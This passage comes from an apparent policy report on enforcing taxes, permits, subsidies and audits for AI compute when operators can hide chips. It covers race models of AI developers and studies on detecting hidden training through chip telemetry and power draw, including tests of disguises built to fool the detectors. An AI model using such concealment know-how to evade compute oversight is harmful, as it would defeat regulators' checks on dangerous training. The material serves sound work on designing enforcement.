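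The theory also assumes a large market, whereas a permit scheme for the largest AI training jobs would have few traders, because very few developers run such jobs. Malik warns that in a market this small, one firm's cheating can noticeably change the price that all the others pay. A firm that is caught will expect closer attention in future and buy more permits, so the price jumps and honest firms have to adjust as well.

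Stranlund and Dhanda (1999), in *Endogenous Monitoring and Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System*, ask how an authority with a fixed budget should divide its audits among very different firms. In their model, dirtier firms cheat no more than cleaner ones, because any firm can buy permits instead of cutting emissions, and all firms face the same permit price. A firm that adopts cleaner technology pollutes less and sells its spare permits, but cheats just as much as before. An authority should therefore audit all firms equally if they face the same penalties and cost the same to inspect.

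This advice probably needs changing for AI chips, because concealment costs some operators more than others. A cloud customer's provider has invoices for the computing it sold, while a firm that owns its machines may leave no such record with anyone else. In the invented market, an operator whose concealment costs rise half as fast as another's hides twice as many hours. Regulators therefore have a good reason to audit owned hardware more often, but no similar reason to single out developers with inefficient software.

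The authority can also link the fine to the permit price. With a fixed $4 fine, full compliance requires a 12.5% chance of detection when a permit costs 50 cents, and twice that if the price doubles. If the fine is instead eight times the permit price, a 12.5% chance is enough at any price. Stranlund and Chavez (2000), in *Effective enforcement of a transferable emissions permit system with a self-reporting requirement*, recommend this link because it keeps the amount of monitoring steady.

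When firms can't trade their limits, the expected fine acts as a tax on any use above the limit. Sandmo shows that this implicit tax varies between firms, because they judge the risk differently and exceed their limits by different amounts, so the cuts don't necessarily come from the firms that can make them most cheaply. Building on Harford's *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (1987), he finds that requiring firms to report their own excess can solve this problem. Each firm pays a fixed charge for every unit it reports, and a separate penalty if an audit finds more. The fixed charge then works like an ordinary tax, and total use no longer depends on enforcement.

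### When hidden hours do more harm

The example so far assumes that a hidden hour does no more harm than a declared one. That is reasonable for electricity use, where a kilowatt-hour has the same effect whether or not anyone reports it, but much less so for safety, because an operator with hidden chips can use them for work that an inspector would stop.

Suppose a hidden hour does k times the harm of a declared one. Before the tax, operators declared all 150,000 hours, which did 150 units of harm. Under the 50-cent levy with 5% detection, they declare 70,000 hours and hide 30,000, so harm is 70 + 30k units. If k is greater than about 2.7, the levy increases total harm even though it cuts total use by a third.

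The table gives this breakeven multiple for each case, with hours in thousands a month.

| Case | Total hours | Declared | Hidden | Multiple at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levy or cap | 150 | 150 | 0 | – |
| 50-cent levy, 5% detection | 100 | 70 | 30 | 2.7 |
| 50-cent levy, 10% detection | 100 | 90 | 10 | 6 |
| 50-cent levy, 5% detection, cheap concealment | 108 | 0 | 108 | 1.4 |
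| 100,000 permits, 5% detection | 115 | 100 | 15 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 permits, 10% detection | 105 | 100 | 5 | 10 |

The comparison between taxes and permits also depends on k. At 5% detection, the permit scheme allows 15,000 more hours than the tax, but users hide half as many hours because the lower price makes hiding less profitable. If a hidden hour does more than twice the harm of a declared one, the permit scheme is better than the tax. A government concerned about energy would tend to prefer the tax here, while one concerned about what happens on hidden machines might prefer permits.

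The best tax rate also changes. Above 20 cents, each extra cent on the levy reduces reported use by 2,000 hours. Operators stop using 1,000 of those hours and hide the other 1,000. If k is greater than 2, raising the levy above 20 cents does more harm than good, so the best levy is 20 cents, which equals the expected penalty. At that rate, operators use 130,000 hours and have no reason to hide any.

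Stranlund also argues for starting from full compliance in *Should We Impose Emissions Taxes That Firms Evade?* (2010), but for more practical reasons. The authority can set the tax equal to the expected penalty without knowing any firm's costs, and it never has to pay for prosecutions. He finds that tolerating evasion can save on monitoring only if the authority can watch a firm more closely when it sees signs of high emissions, if courts are more likely to punish larger frauds, or if managers dislike risk. Even then, tolerating evasion is worthwhile only if the saving exceeds the cost of punishing the evaders.

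Stranlund also separates detection from punishment. If courts penalised only half of the violations that inspectors found, the expected penalty in the example and the highest levy that operators would pay in full would both fall from 20 cents to 10.

Nobody seems to have measured k for AI compute, and it probably varies widely between uses. It is about 1 for a firm that hides some chips only to save money and runs the same customer-service model on all its chips, but it could be very large for a developer that hides a training run because an evaluator would have stopped it.

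### Subsidies and false claims

With a subsidy, operators gain by reporting too much instead of too little. Suppose an agency pays 50 cents for each chip-hour of safety research, and operators can relabel ordinary work as research. The chance of detection is still 5% and the penalty is still $4. If the cost of disguising one more hour rises by 1 cent with every thousand hours disguised, operators falsely claim 30,000 hours a month, and the agency pays $15,000 for research that wasn't done.

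These false claims waste money without increasing total compute use. Operators would have run those hours anyway, and because disguising more hours isn't worth the cost, the next ordinary hour still costs them the full $2.00. But if disguise is cheap enough, operators claim the subsidy on every hour they run, and the next hour becomes cheaper. At a disguise cost of 0.001u, ordinary use rises from 150,000 to about 164,000 hours. The subsidy then expands ordinary AI work, possibly including the work the agency was trying to crowd out.

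Subsidies can also reduce violations of a rule. Harford's 1978 paper finds that when firms face a limit they can break, subsidies towards the cost of complying can reduce both violations and total waste. By analogy, if a firm exceeds a compute limit because efficient software is expensive to write, subsidising the software may reduce the excess. The agency could check how this subsidy was used more easily than it could check a claim about safety research, because it could inspect the software.

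### Ways around poor monitoring

When an authority can't observe an activity, it can sometimes charge for something related that it can observe. Eskeland and Devarajan (1996), in *Taxing bads by taxing goods*, call such charges "presumptive" because the authority presumes that the visible activity causes the harm. For example, a city that can't measure each vehicle's emissions can still tax fuel. Eskeland and Devarajan argue that a tax like this, together with measures that reduce emissions per unit of output, can imitate an ideal pollution tax fairly well.

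The invented market shows why this may help against evasion. Suppose the government collects 30 of the 50 cents through a tax on electricity, which hidden chips also consume, and only 20 cents through the levy on declared hours. The full price stays at $2.50 and total use at 100,000 hours. But hiding an hour now saves only 20 cents, no more than the expected penalty, so operators hide nothing. If each chip draws 1.25 kilowatts, though, collecting 30 cents per chip-hour requires an electricity tax of 24 cents per kilowatt-hour, 24 times the rate in Salinas's bill.

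A tax on buying AI chips would leave most other computing untaxed. If a chip runs for 25,000 hours over its life, 30 cents an hour comes to $7,500 at the point of sale. The tax can't reach chips people already own or smuggled chips that never pass through a taxed sale, and it charges careful and reckless buyers the same. It tracks economic value at least as poorly as the operations tax that Irwin and colleagues criticise, because a chip can be used for almost anything.

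A refund can make the charge more selective. The classic case is rubbish, where charging households for collection encourages some of them to dump or burn their waste, and authorities cannot charge for dumping they do not see. Fullerton and Kinnaman (1993), in *Garbage, Recycling, and Illicit Burning or Dumping*, show that a tax on all goods, with a rebate for proper disposal, discourages dumping indirectly. *Deposit-Refund Systems in Practice and Theory* (2011) lists deposits on drink containers, car batteries, motor oil, tyres and electronics.

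Fullerton and Wolverton (2003), in *The Two-Part Instrument in a Second-Best World*, generalise the idea. In their simplest model, households divide a fixed resource among home use, a clean good and a dirty good. The ideal tax on the dirty good equals the damage that one more unit does to everyone. If the government can't collect that tax, it can tax all earnings at the same rate and refund the tax on every clean purchase. Households then bear the tax only on what they spend on the dirty good, without anyone having to measure that spending. The tax and the refund needn't apply to the same product or even the same person.

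For AI chips, the buyer would pay a deposit at the point of sale and get it back in instalments by proving registered use. Let d be the deposit per expected hour of use. Declared hours earn the refund and still pay the levy, while hidden hours forfeit the refund, so the operator's rule becomes

d + pF + c'(u) = t

With a deposit of 30 cents, nobody in the example hides anything, so the deposit works as well as the electricity tax. An honest operator's only cost is the interest it loses on its money, but that is not trivial. At 8% a year, the interest on $7,500 is initially $600, or nearly 10 cents per hour of use if a chip runs for 70% of the year. The deposit in Bornstein and Bedi's survey would avoid this cost by paying interest.

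The deposit also shifts the burden of proof to the owner, who has to produce the chip to get the refund. The authority no longer has to find it. Somebody still has to judge the evidence, so a refund for registration looks more workable than a refund for safe use. Fullerton and Wolverton warn of problems with the general scheme, including an initial tax that is difficult to enforce and trade between places with different rules. An owner might buy chips in a country without deposits and claim refunds in a country that has them, unless each refund is tied to a serial number for which somebody paid a deposit.

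A government could instead pay operators to register, which would also reach chips sold before the scheme began. However, paying them per declared hour increases total use. A payment of 10 cents per declared hour, combined with the 50-cent levy, has the same effect as cutting the levy to 40 cents. Hidden hours fall from 30,000 to 20,000, but total use rises from 100,000 to 110,000 hours. Without any levy, the same payment would raise use from 150,000 to 160,000 hours.

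A lump sum doesn't make the next hour cheaper, so it needn't increase use as long as it doesn't keep extra operators in business or help them buy chips they couldn't otherwise afford. But an operator can register only some of its chips and still collect the whole payment. In the example, hiding 30,000 hours saves $15,000 in tax and costs $6,000 in expected penalties and $4,500 in concealment, a net gain of $4,500 a month. If an operator that gets caught loses only that month's payment, and the chance of detection is 5%, the payment must be at least $90,000 to offset the gain. That is more than the levy would raise if everyone paid it. A payment of $5,000 a month could deter hiding about as well if a caught operator lost it for a year and a half. Benefits that an operator expects to keep receiving are therefore more useful than a single bonus for signing up.

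The last remedy is to audit past violators closely and everyone else lightly. The economist Winston Harrington showed in 1988 that this can increase compliance when an authority has few inspectors and can impose only limited fines. A firm that fails an audit moves into the closely audited group and leaves it by passing a later audit.

Suppose compliance costs a firm $100,000 a year and the largest possible fine is $400,000. With random audits, the authority would have to inspect at least 25% of firms each year to make compliance worthwhile. Suppose it instead inspects 5% of the ordinary group and 15% of the watched group. Firms in the ordinary group still cheat. For a firm in the watched group that values next year's dollar at 95 cents, returning to the ordinary group is worth about $317,000. If it cheats and is inspected, it loses that opportunity and pays the $400,000 fine. A 15% chance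 of losing $717,000 is an expected loss of more than $107,000, which exceeds the $100,000 cost of compliance, so the firm complies.

In the long run, a quarter of the firms are in the watched group at any time. The authority inspects an average of 7.5% of firms a year and gets a quarter of all firms to comply, whereas random audits at that rate would get none to comply. *Enforcement of Environmental Policies* notes that perfect targeting by cost would require detailed information about every firm's operations, while Harrington's rule needs only a list of past inspection results. But like Christoph's random audits, the rule misses operators that are on no list, and an operator can leave the watched group if it can close down and reopen under another name.

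### Where AI breaks the assumptions

The invented operators care only about average profit. Sandmo shows that operators who dislike risk hide less, but total use under a tax still depends only on the tax rate. Attitudes to risk do affect total use under limits that firms can't trade, because the expected fine takes the place of the tax. Operators that welcome risk are more worrying for AI. A developer close to bankruptcy has little left to lose from a fine, and one that believes it is in a race may not care much about being fined.

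Chips that owners have already paid for are a bigger problem. The example assumed that operators could always rent chips at $2.00, so a higher full price meant less use. But in the short run, the number of chips is roughly fixed. Suppose the existing chips can supply 150,000 hours a month and cost 30 cents an hour to run. Under a 50-cent levy, owners would rather accept a lower rent than leave chips idle, so the rent falls to $1.50. The full price remains $2.00, and operators still use 150,000 hours but now hide 30,000 of them. The levy therefore does net harm if a hidden hour is even slightly worse than a declared one.

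A cap doesn't reduce use at first either. With 100,000 permits, the permit price rises to 70 cents, the rent falls to $1.30, and operators hide the other 50,000 hours. These instruments would start to reduce use only as owners bought fewer new chips. A government that needed a quick reduction couldn't rely on them unless it enforced them well.

A government can in principle make up for rare detection with larger fines, since only the product pF matters, but penalties also have limits. With a 1% chance of detection, a 50-cent levy needs a penalty of $50 per hidden hour. The firm that keeps 300 chips off the books all year would owe $131 million. If its 1,000 chips are worth $30,000 each, selling them all would cover less than a quarter of the fine. Once a fine exceeds everything a firm owns, a larger one adds no deterrence. An operator that has already hidden enough hours to reach that limit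 can also hide more at no further penalty, which again breaks the link between the tax rate and total use.

The assumption that harm accumulates hour by hour fails most seriously. Suppose an ordinary hour does 10 cents of harm, but the 30,000 hidden hours also carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 billion accident that inspectors would have prevented. That chance adds $100,000 of expected harm, or $3.33 for each hidden hour. This makes a hidden hour about 34 times as harmful as a declared one, far above the multiple of 2.7 at which the levy stops being worthwhile. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 1 in 10,000 probability, which nobody knows how to estimate.

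A fine after such an accident would not repair much either, since the operator couldn't pay for the damage. Sandmo quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that "a fee entitles one to what one has paid for". This is a sensible way to treat an extra hour of a customer-service model. Faivre and Cen worry that even for privacy loss and discrimination, a price would let companies treat harm as a permissible business cost. Selling the right to a training run that could cause a catastrophe makes little sense at any price a government could calculate, and a ban or a licence would at least avoid selling it.

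## Models of AI developers facing prices, rewards and penalties

The operators in the invented market chose only how much compute to use and how much of it to hide. AI developers also choose how careful to be while they race one another. A tax or subsidy on compute can therefore change both how much compute a developer buys and how much of it goes to safety. Economists and game theorists have modelled this choice in several ways. None of the models below includes a developer that hides its hardware, but each is clear enough about what the authority can see to work out what would change if it saw less.

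### When dearer compute makes a race safer

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race between AI developers that buy compute and divide it between improving their systems' performance and making them safer. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so one that performs three times as well as its only rival wins 75% of the time. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets it and everybody suffers a loss. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

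Performance P and safety S depend on compute as follows:

P = B × X_p^β

S = A × X_s^α × P^(−θ)

Here X_p and X_s are the compute used for performance and for safety, B and A measure how productive that compute is, and β and α measure how quickly results improve as a developer adds more. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. S is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so an S of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of avoiding one.

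When compute gets more expensive, developers do less safety work, which makes a disaster more likely. But they also build weaker systems, which are easier to make safe when θ is positive. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price increases safety only if

θ > α/β

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1. Two developers each have an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster, which gives a 64% chance that both avoid one. A price rise then makes each developer halve both kinds of work. If θ is 1.5, the chance of a safe outcome rises to 68%. If θ is 0.5, it falls to 59%. (Developers would also change the balance between the two kinds of work, which would dampen these effects without reversing them.)

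Even a perfectly enforced compute tax could make AI development more dangerous. Whether it would depends on a number that Jensen and colleagues don't estimate. They point out that far less research exists on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does.

The authority in this model knows every developer's characteristics and can set a different price for each one. It can't control how developers divide their compute, but it never has to look for hidden compute, because developers buy all their compute at the price it sets.

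Evasion needn't change the result much, because a developer that still declares some of its chips faces the full tax on the next one, as in the single-firm case. But a developer whose entire cluster is unregistered pays less than its rivals for every chip. The tax then works like a subsidy to that developer, and the model is useful for analysing what happens when one competitor gets cheaper compute.

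### Giving one developer cheaper compute

In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a safe outcome almost certain. Its rivals can't keep up, so it can spend its subsidized compute on safety. A small subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely, because it lowers the price of compute without ending the race. The result for large subsidies assumes that developers want performance only in order to win. If they also valued a more capable system for its own sake, the leader would have a reason to keep improving performance.

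Most real subsidies would be too small to end a race, so it matters who gets them. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and test the effect of a half-price discount. When θ is moderately high, the best policy is to give the discount to the more productive developer, because this widens its lead and takes some pressure off it. When θ is very high, no subsidy is best. When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, it is better to help the weaker developer, because a wider gap would push that developer to cut corners.

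Whether it is better to subsidise the more safety-conscious developer depends partly on how much the developers disagree about the difficulty of achieving safety. If one believes safety is hard to achieve, its rival thinks it trivially easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the first is better. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, subsidising the rival may be better.

Subsidising the less worried developer can be better when the two agree about the difficulty but one expects to lose twice as much from a disaster. In one example, this holds at every value of θ. A discount for the more worried developer makes its rival cut corners on safety to keep up, and the more worried developer may not be able to compensate. If the less worried developer gets the discount instead, its lead lets it spend more on safety, and its rival doesn't cut corners much in response.

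By that logic, a careless developer with a cheap hidden cluster could make the race safer. I wouldn't rely on this conclusion, because the model has no inspectors and so leaves out the extra harm that hidden chips can do. It also doesn't let developers enter or leave the race, although cheap untaxed chips could bring in a developer that would otherwise have stayed out. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers rather than by proving them. The results are more useful as evidence that modest subsidies can backfire than for deciding who should get one.

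### Sanctions and rewards in a race

A second group of models replaces the price of compute with direct penalties and rewards. The base model comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers race through a series of rounds, working either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs more, and unsafe work is v times as fast. If an unsafe developer wins, it has a probability r of losing everything in a disaster. The paper follows a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing well.

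In the main example, the prize is worth 10,000, safe developers need 100 rounds to reach it, and unsafe developers progress 1.5 times as fast (v = 1.5). Ignoring small costs and earnings along the way, two safe developers average 50 each per round. With a 60% risk of disaster from unsafe work, two unsafe developers average 30 each, but an unsafe developer racing a safe one averages 60 and the safe one gets nothing. Against an even mix of rivals, unsafe work earns 45 and safe work 25, so developers drift towards unsafe work even though they would all do better if everyone were safe.

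The same comparison gives two thresholds for r. Developers as a group do better with safe work if r is above 1 − 1/v, or 33% here, but they adopt it without outside pressure only if r is above 1 − 1/(3v), or 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone, and they think it is the only region where a short race needs regulation. The zone grows with more competitors, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

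In the model, unsafe development is the preferred outcome when the risk of disaster is below 33%, and the paper describes penalties in that range as over-regulation. That term is questionable if the disaster could hurt the public. A 30% risk counts as acceptable because the calculation includes only the developers' own gains and losses.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers that can slow down a rival that has just worked unsafely or speed up one that has worked safely. Either response also slows down the developer that makes it. Applied to compute, the sanction would be taking away chips and the reward would be granting extra ones.

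When the risk is above 78%, neither sanctions nor rewards change the outcome, since developers already work safely. In the dilemma zone, sanctions generally work better. Even a sanction that slows the punisher as much as the offender can remove the dilemma, provided that it stops the offender completely. Rewards need to speed up the recipient much more than they slow the giver. If a reward takes 1.5 units of speed from the giver and adds 3 to the recipient's, the risk level above which rewarders have the advantage over unsafe developers falls from 78% to 44%. Below 33%, sanctions that slow the offender a lot and the punisher only a little suppress risk-taking that would have benefited the developers, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is known to be high.

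These sanctions rely on perfect sight, because a developer always knows what its rival did in the previous round. Suppose instead that a sanction strong enough to stop the offender takes effect with probability q, and that otherwise the offender stays hidden for the whole race. The offender's average winnings against a safe rival then fall by the fraction q, and developers that sanction have the advantage only if

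r > 1 − 1/(v(3 − 2q))

When detection is certain, the threshold is 33% and the dilemma disappears. The threshold rises to 67% when the chance of detection is 50%, and to 76% when it is 10%, which is hardly better than no sanctions.

The chance of catching an unsafe developer depends heavily on whether one missed in one round faces a fresh inspection in the next. Such a developer needs about 67 rounds to finish, so an independent 10% chance of being caught in each round adds up to a 99.9% chance overall. But if its chips are unregistered, repeated audits add little, as with Christoph's permit scheme.

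The 2019 model includes imperfect detection, but a developer caught working unsafely loses only that round's earnings. In the short race above, that is at most 2.4 per round, while the prize is worth 150 per round before allowing for disaster, so detection makes almost no difference, whatever the detection rate.

In a race of a million rounds, the prize is too distant to matter much, and the chance of detection largely decides which strategy does better. With the same payoffs and a 50% chance of detection, always working safely has the advantage over always working unsafely at any level of disaster risk. With a 5% chance, it has the advantage only if the risk of disaster is above about 60%. That threshold falls to about 25% for developers that begin safely and then copy their rival's last move. However, they can only copy moves they can see, so a hidden cluster would weaken this mutual policing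 as well.

### Penalties for breaking a promise

An authority that penalises every unsafe developer needs to know whether the risk is high enough to justify the penalties. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme meant to avoid this problem, in which developers choose whether to pledge to work safely. Those that refuse can take risks openly without penalty, but those that pledge and then cheat face a penalty, either from the rival they deceived or from an outside institution.

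However, a developer that refuses to pledge gains no head start over many of those that do, because they will work safely only if their rival has pledged too. When the risk is low, most developers end up refusing and taking risks, which is the best outcome for them as a group. In the dilemma zone, when sanctions are costly to impose, pledging reduces unsafe work more than sanctions alone do. But if punishment is inefficient, some developers pledge and cheat.

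Han and colleagues assume that somebody notices every broken pledge. If developers can cheat unnoticed, they can gain by making a pledge and breaking it, because the pledge persuades their rival to slow down. At a disaster risk of 60%, the formula above gives honest developers the advantage over cheats only if the sanction takes effect more than two times in three. Once everyone is honest, a chance of punishment just over one in six is enough to keep them honest, because honesty earns 50 and cheating would earn 60 only if it went unpunished. Weak enforcement might therefore sustain a voluntary scheme more easily than it could establish one. That would favour spending the most on inspection at the beginning, though the model is very simple.

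### Paying the people who look

In practice someone has to invest in detection, but the models so far have treated the chance of detection as fixed. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) considers private auditors that the government licenses to check AI companies. An auditor can be careful, which costs it 1 unit more per company and gives it a 60% chance of detecting unsafe work, or careless, which detects nothing. The companies can see which kind of auditor they have, but the government can't.

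The government could pay a bounty for every unsafe company that the auditor catches. Alternatively, it could pay the auditor regardless and take the money back if it learns that the auditor missed an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call this second arrangement a vigilant incentive. The table gives the auditor's net earnings per company when the payment is 1.2 units.

| How companies behave | Bounty: careful auditor | Bounty: careless auditor | Vigilant: careful auditor | Vigilant: careless auditor |
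|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The first row shows what is wrong with bounties. A careful auditor frightens companies into working safely and then has nobody to catch, so it loses money by being good at its job. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because the auditor still collects nothing. The vigilant payment rewards deterrence instead. It needs to be only slightly larger than the extra cost of care, although auditors can grow complacent if companies become safe whatever the auditor does. (A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a change in how auditors of real factories were chosen and paid.)

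The vigilant payment depends on the government discovering what the auditors missed, and Bova and colleagues accept that this requires separate monitoring. If the government discovers only a tenth of the missed cases, a careless auditor keeps its payment nine times out of ten. The payment must then exceed 10 units rather than 1 to make care worthwhile, and the government has to pay it for every company. Even a careful auditor can lose its payment over a hidden cluster that the company never showed it, so good auditors might reasonably refuse the work.

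Better detection isn't always an improvement in this model either. In the main example, a detection rate of about 60% works best, because a higher rate also deters risks that are worth taking under the model's assumptions. When harms to the public are large, this drawback matters less, and both higher detection and larger payments are justified.

The case against bounties applies less strongly to rewards for informants. An employee who already knows about undeclared machines doesn't have to invest in finding them, so rewards can still attract informants when deterrence has made violations rare. False accusations, which Bova and colleagues also worry about, remain a problem for both bounties and informant rewards.

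### Compute subsidies and consumers

Governments also subsidise compute to improve products rather than to influence safety. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study a company that provides a general AI model and two competing firms that adapt it for their customers. A law-software firm, for example, might train the model further on legal documents. More data improves a firm's product, but the provider's compute bill and the firm's cost of preparing the data both rise with the square of the amount of data.

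When a subsidy covers part of the provider's compute bill, the provider charges less for this extra training. The firms then use more data, their products improve and consumers always benefit. Qian and colleagues find that the benefit exceeds the cost of the subsidy only if compute and data preparation are both fairly cheap and the subsidy rate isn't too high. Otherwise the subsidy either buys little improvement or pays for too much additional training. Beijing covers up to 30% of some firms' compute costs and Shenzhen up to 50%, but the model can't show whether those rates are too high without estimates of the firms' costs.

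A simplified version, in which the two firms serve separate customers, gives a sense of the sizes. If V is the amount of data each firm uses, let the provider's compute bill for each firm be 0.3V² and the firm's preparation cost also be 0.3V². A 10% subsidy then produces $1.06 of consumer benefit for every dollar the government spends, while a 30% subsidy produces 94 cents. If compute costs twice as much, even the 10% subsidy returns only about 80 cents. Falling compute costs can therefore turn a wasteful subsidy into a worthwhile one. (This is a fairly strict test, because it ignores any gain in the companies' profits.)

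The government in this model sees the provider's true compute bill and pays a share of it. The model does not let the provider choose between safe and unsafe work, or pass off other computing as subsidised training. In the example where each dollar returns $1.06, false claims that padded the bill by only a little over 6% would cancel the entire gain.

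## Technical studies: how much AI hardware can be found and metered

The earlier worked examples assume a 5% or 10% chance of detection because nobody has measured the real chance for AI chips. But technical studies give a fair idea of which chips an authority could find today and what it could learn about the ones it found.

### Chips with no known owner

Epoch AI counts advanced AI chips and estimates who owns them. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, uses Epoch's estimates from mid-2026. Of about 20.2 million chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million (78%) to the company that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and owners it couldn't identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace much of this remainder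 and leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Finding the buildings is harder. Epoch had catalogued sites that house 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. A more thorough search would probably find more, because Epoch looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images. A tax office can also demand records that Epoch can't.

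For a yearly fee on chip ownership, the 78% matters more than the 15%, because the authority needs to know whom to bill but not where the chips are. Epoch's estimates would probably be too coarse to check a tax return, though. They might show that a large cloud company owns around a million chips, but not that a firm with 1,000 chips had declared only 700.

The invented market gives a rough idea of how much the untraced chips matter. Suppose their owners use them as heavily as everyone else, pay no levy and attract no customers from taxed operators. If 22% of computing escapes the levy, the 50-cent charge cuts total use from 150,000 hours to 111,000 instead of 100,000. If only a million chips escape, or about 5%, total use falls to 102,500 hours. A government that wanted to reduce total use could accept either result, but both would be much less reassuring to one that feared what a few owners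 might do with a million chips.

### How small a site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that researchers using open sources can still find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) if nobody is hiding them. Smaller sites are much harder to find.

Satellites can spot large AI sites more easily than small ones, mainly because of cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a small building. A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against about 43% of larger ones. A 1-megawatt site has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and a 100-kilowatt site has nothing distinctive for a satellite to photograph.

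The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. An image classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This shows that sites above 10 megawatts can be detected, but four misses are weak evidence that smaller sites can't be. A more determined search might find them, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than they disclose.

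The limit could also be too optimistic, because it assumes that nobody is hiding a site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

Electricity records offer another way to find data centres, which draw large, steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A tax office could manage a list of 30,000 sites but would struggle to compile it, because millions of ordinary commercial customers each use about as much electricity as the smallest sites. If a screen of one million customers wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads to follow. In April 2026, Ansari found no published study that measured how often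 power-based detection of AI training gives false alarms.

The firm with 1,000 chips draws about one megawatt, a tenth of the size at which open-source detection works well. The 300 chips it might hide draw less than a third as much. An authority is therefore unlikely to find them from outside the building and would depend on paperwork or on people who know about them.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026, would give informants between 10% and 30% of the fines collected when their information leads to successful enforcement of export controls, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It would also protect them from dismissal and require credible reports to trigger an investigation within 60 days. After the Senate vote, the bill went to the House of Representatives.

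Even a few informants could be enough to make a firm declare its chips for tax. With a 50-cent levy, a $5 million fine and $300,000 of concealment costs, the firm stops hiding its 300 chips once the chance of detection passes about 20%. Audits alone give a 10% chance. If three employees know about the chips and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting them, the overall chance rises to about 23%, and the firm declares everything. This method also works less well at smaller sites, which need fewer employees.

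### Telling what a known chip is doing

Once an authority has found a chip, it may need to know how heavily the chip is used and for what. When Ansari reviewed the evidence in April, nobody had systematically tested whether software can recognise AI training when the operator disguises it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since done so in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

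Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier to detect whether a chip was training a model. They used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. These readings don't show the customer's data or model. They collected about 117 chip-hours of readings from nine types of chip, over 1,404 runs of AI training, inference and other work such as video processing.

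The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of the 30-second stretches it examined. It missed about 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. It is accurate enough to guide inspectors, but its errors could still distort a tax bill. If a levy applied only to training, and the firm with 1,000 chips spent 20% of its 8.76 million chip-hours on it, the tax office would count about 1.95 million training hours instead of 1.75 million. It would overcharge the firm by 11%, or nearly $100,000 at 50 cents per chip-hour. The office could correct for a known error rate, but the rate depends on what other work the firm does.

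Rahman and Tajdari also ran five rounds in which one side devised new disguises and the other retrained the classifier to catch them. The classifier recognised most new disguises, with an average accuracy of 95.2%. When the evader knew how the classifier worked, detection of new disguises fell to between 43% and 87%. Training spread over several chips was much easier to recognise, at 99.6% or better. This is encouraging because serious training needs many chips, although the largest machines in the experiment had only eight.

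An operator who wants a chip to look as if it is only running a model also has to train more slowly, because training takes about three times as much energy as running a model on the same amount of text. In the tax model, this slowdown would appear as a higher concealment cost. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the slowdown makes disguise uneconomic for the largest training runs.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a different approach, in which the operator declares what a chip does and a verifier checks that it does nothing else. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran and trained a small language model, did unrelated computing, or sat idle. Kimpson then built a statistical model of the declared work alone and set it to flag anything that looked different.

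The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. On a separate test day it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. The simulated operator didn't adapt its disguises to the monitor, so a determined operator might evade it more often. An earlier experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp, which Kimpson summarises, also used electric current and identified training with 97% accuracy in types of model that its classifier hadn't seen. Its detection rate fell to between 48% and 88% for one unfamiliar disguise, until Gargiulo and Kulp added a second test.

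Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. For a chip that is busy running a model, the results are compatible with a rate between zero and about 6.3 false alarms an hour. At the highest rate, the firm with 1,000 chips would set off 6,300 false alarms an hour.

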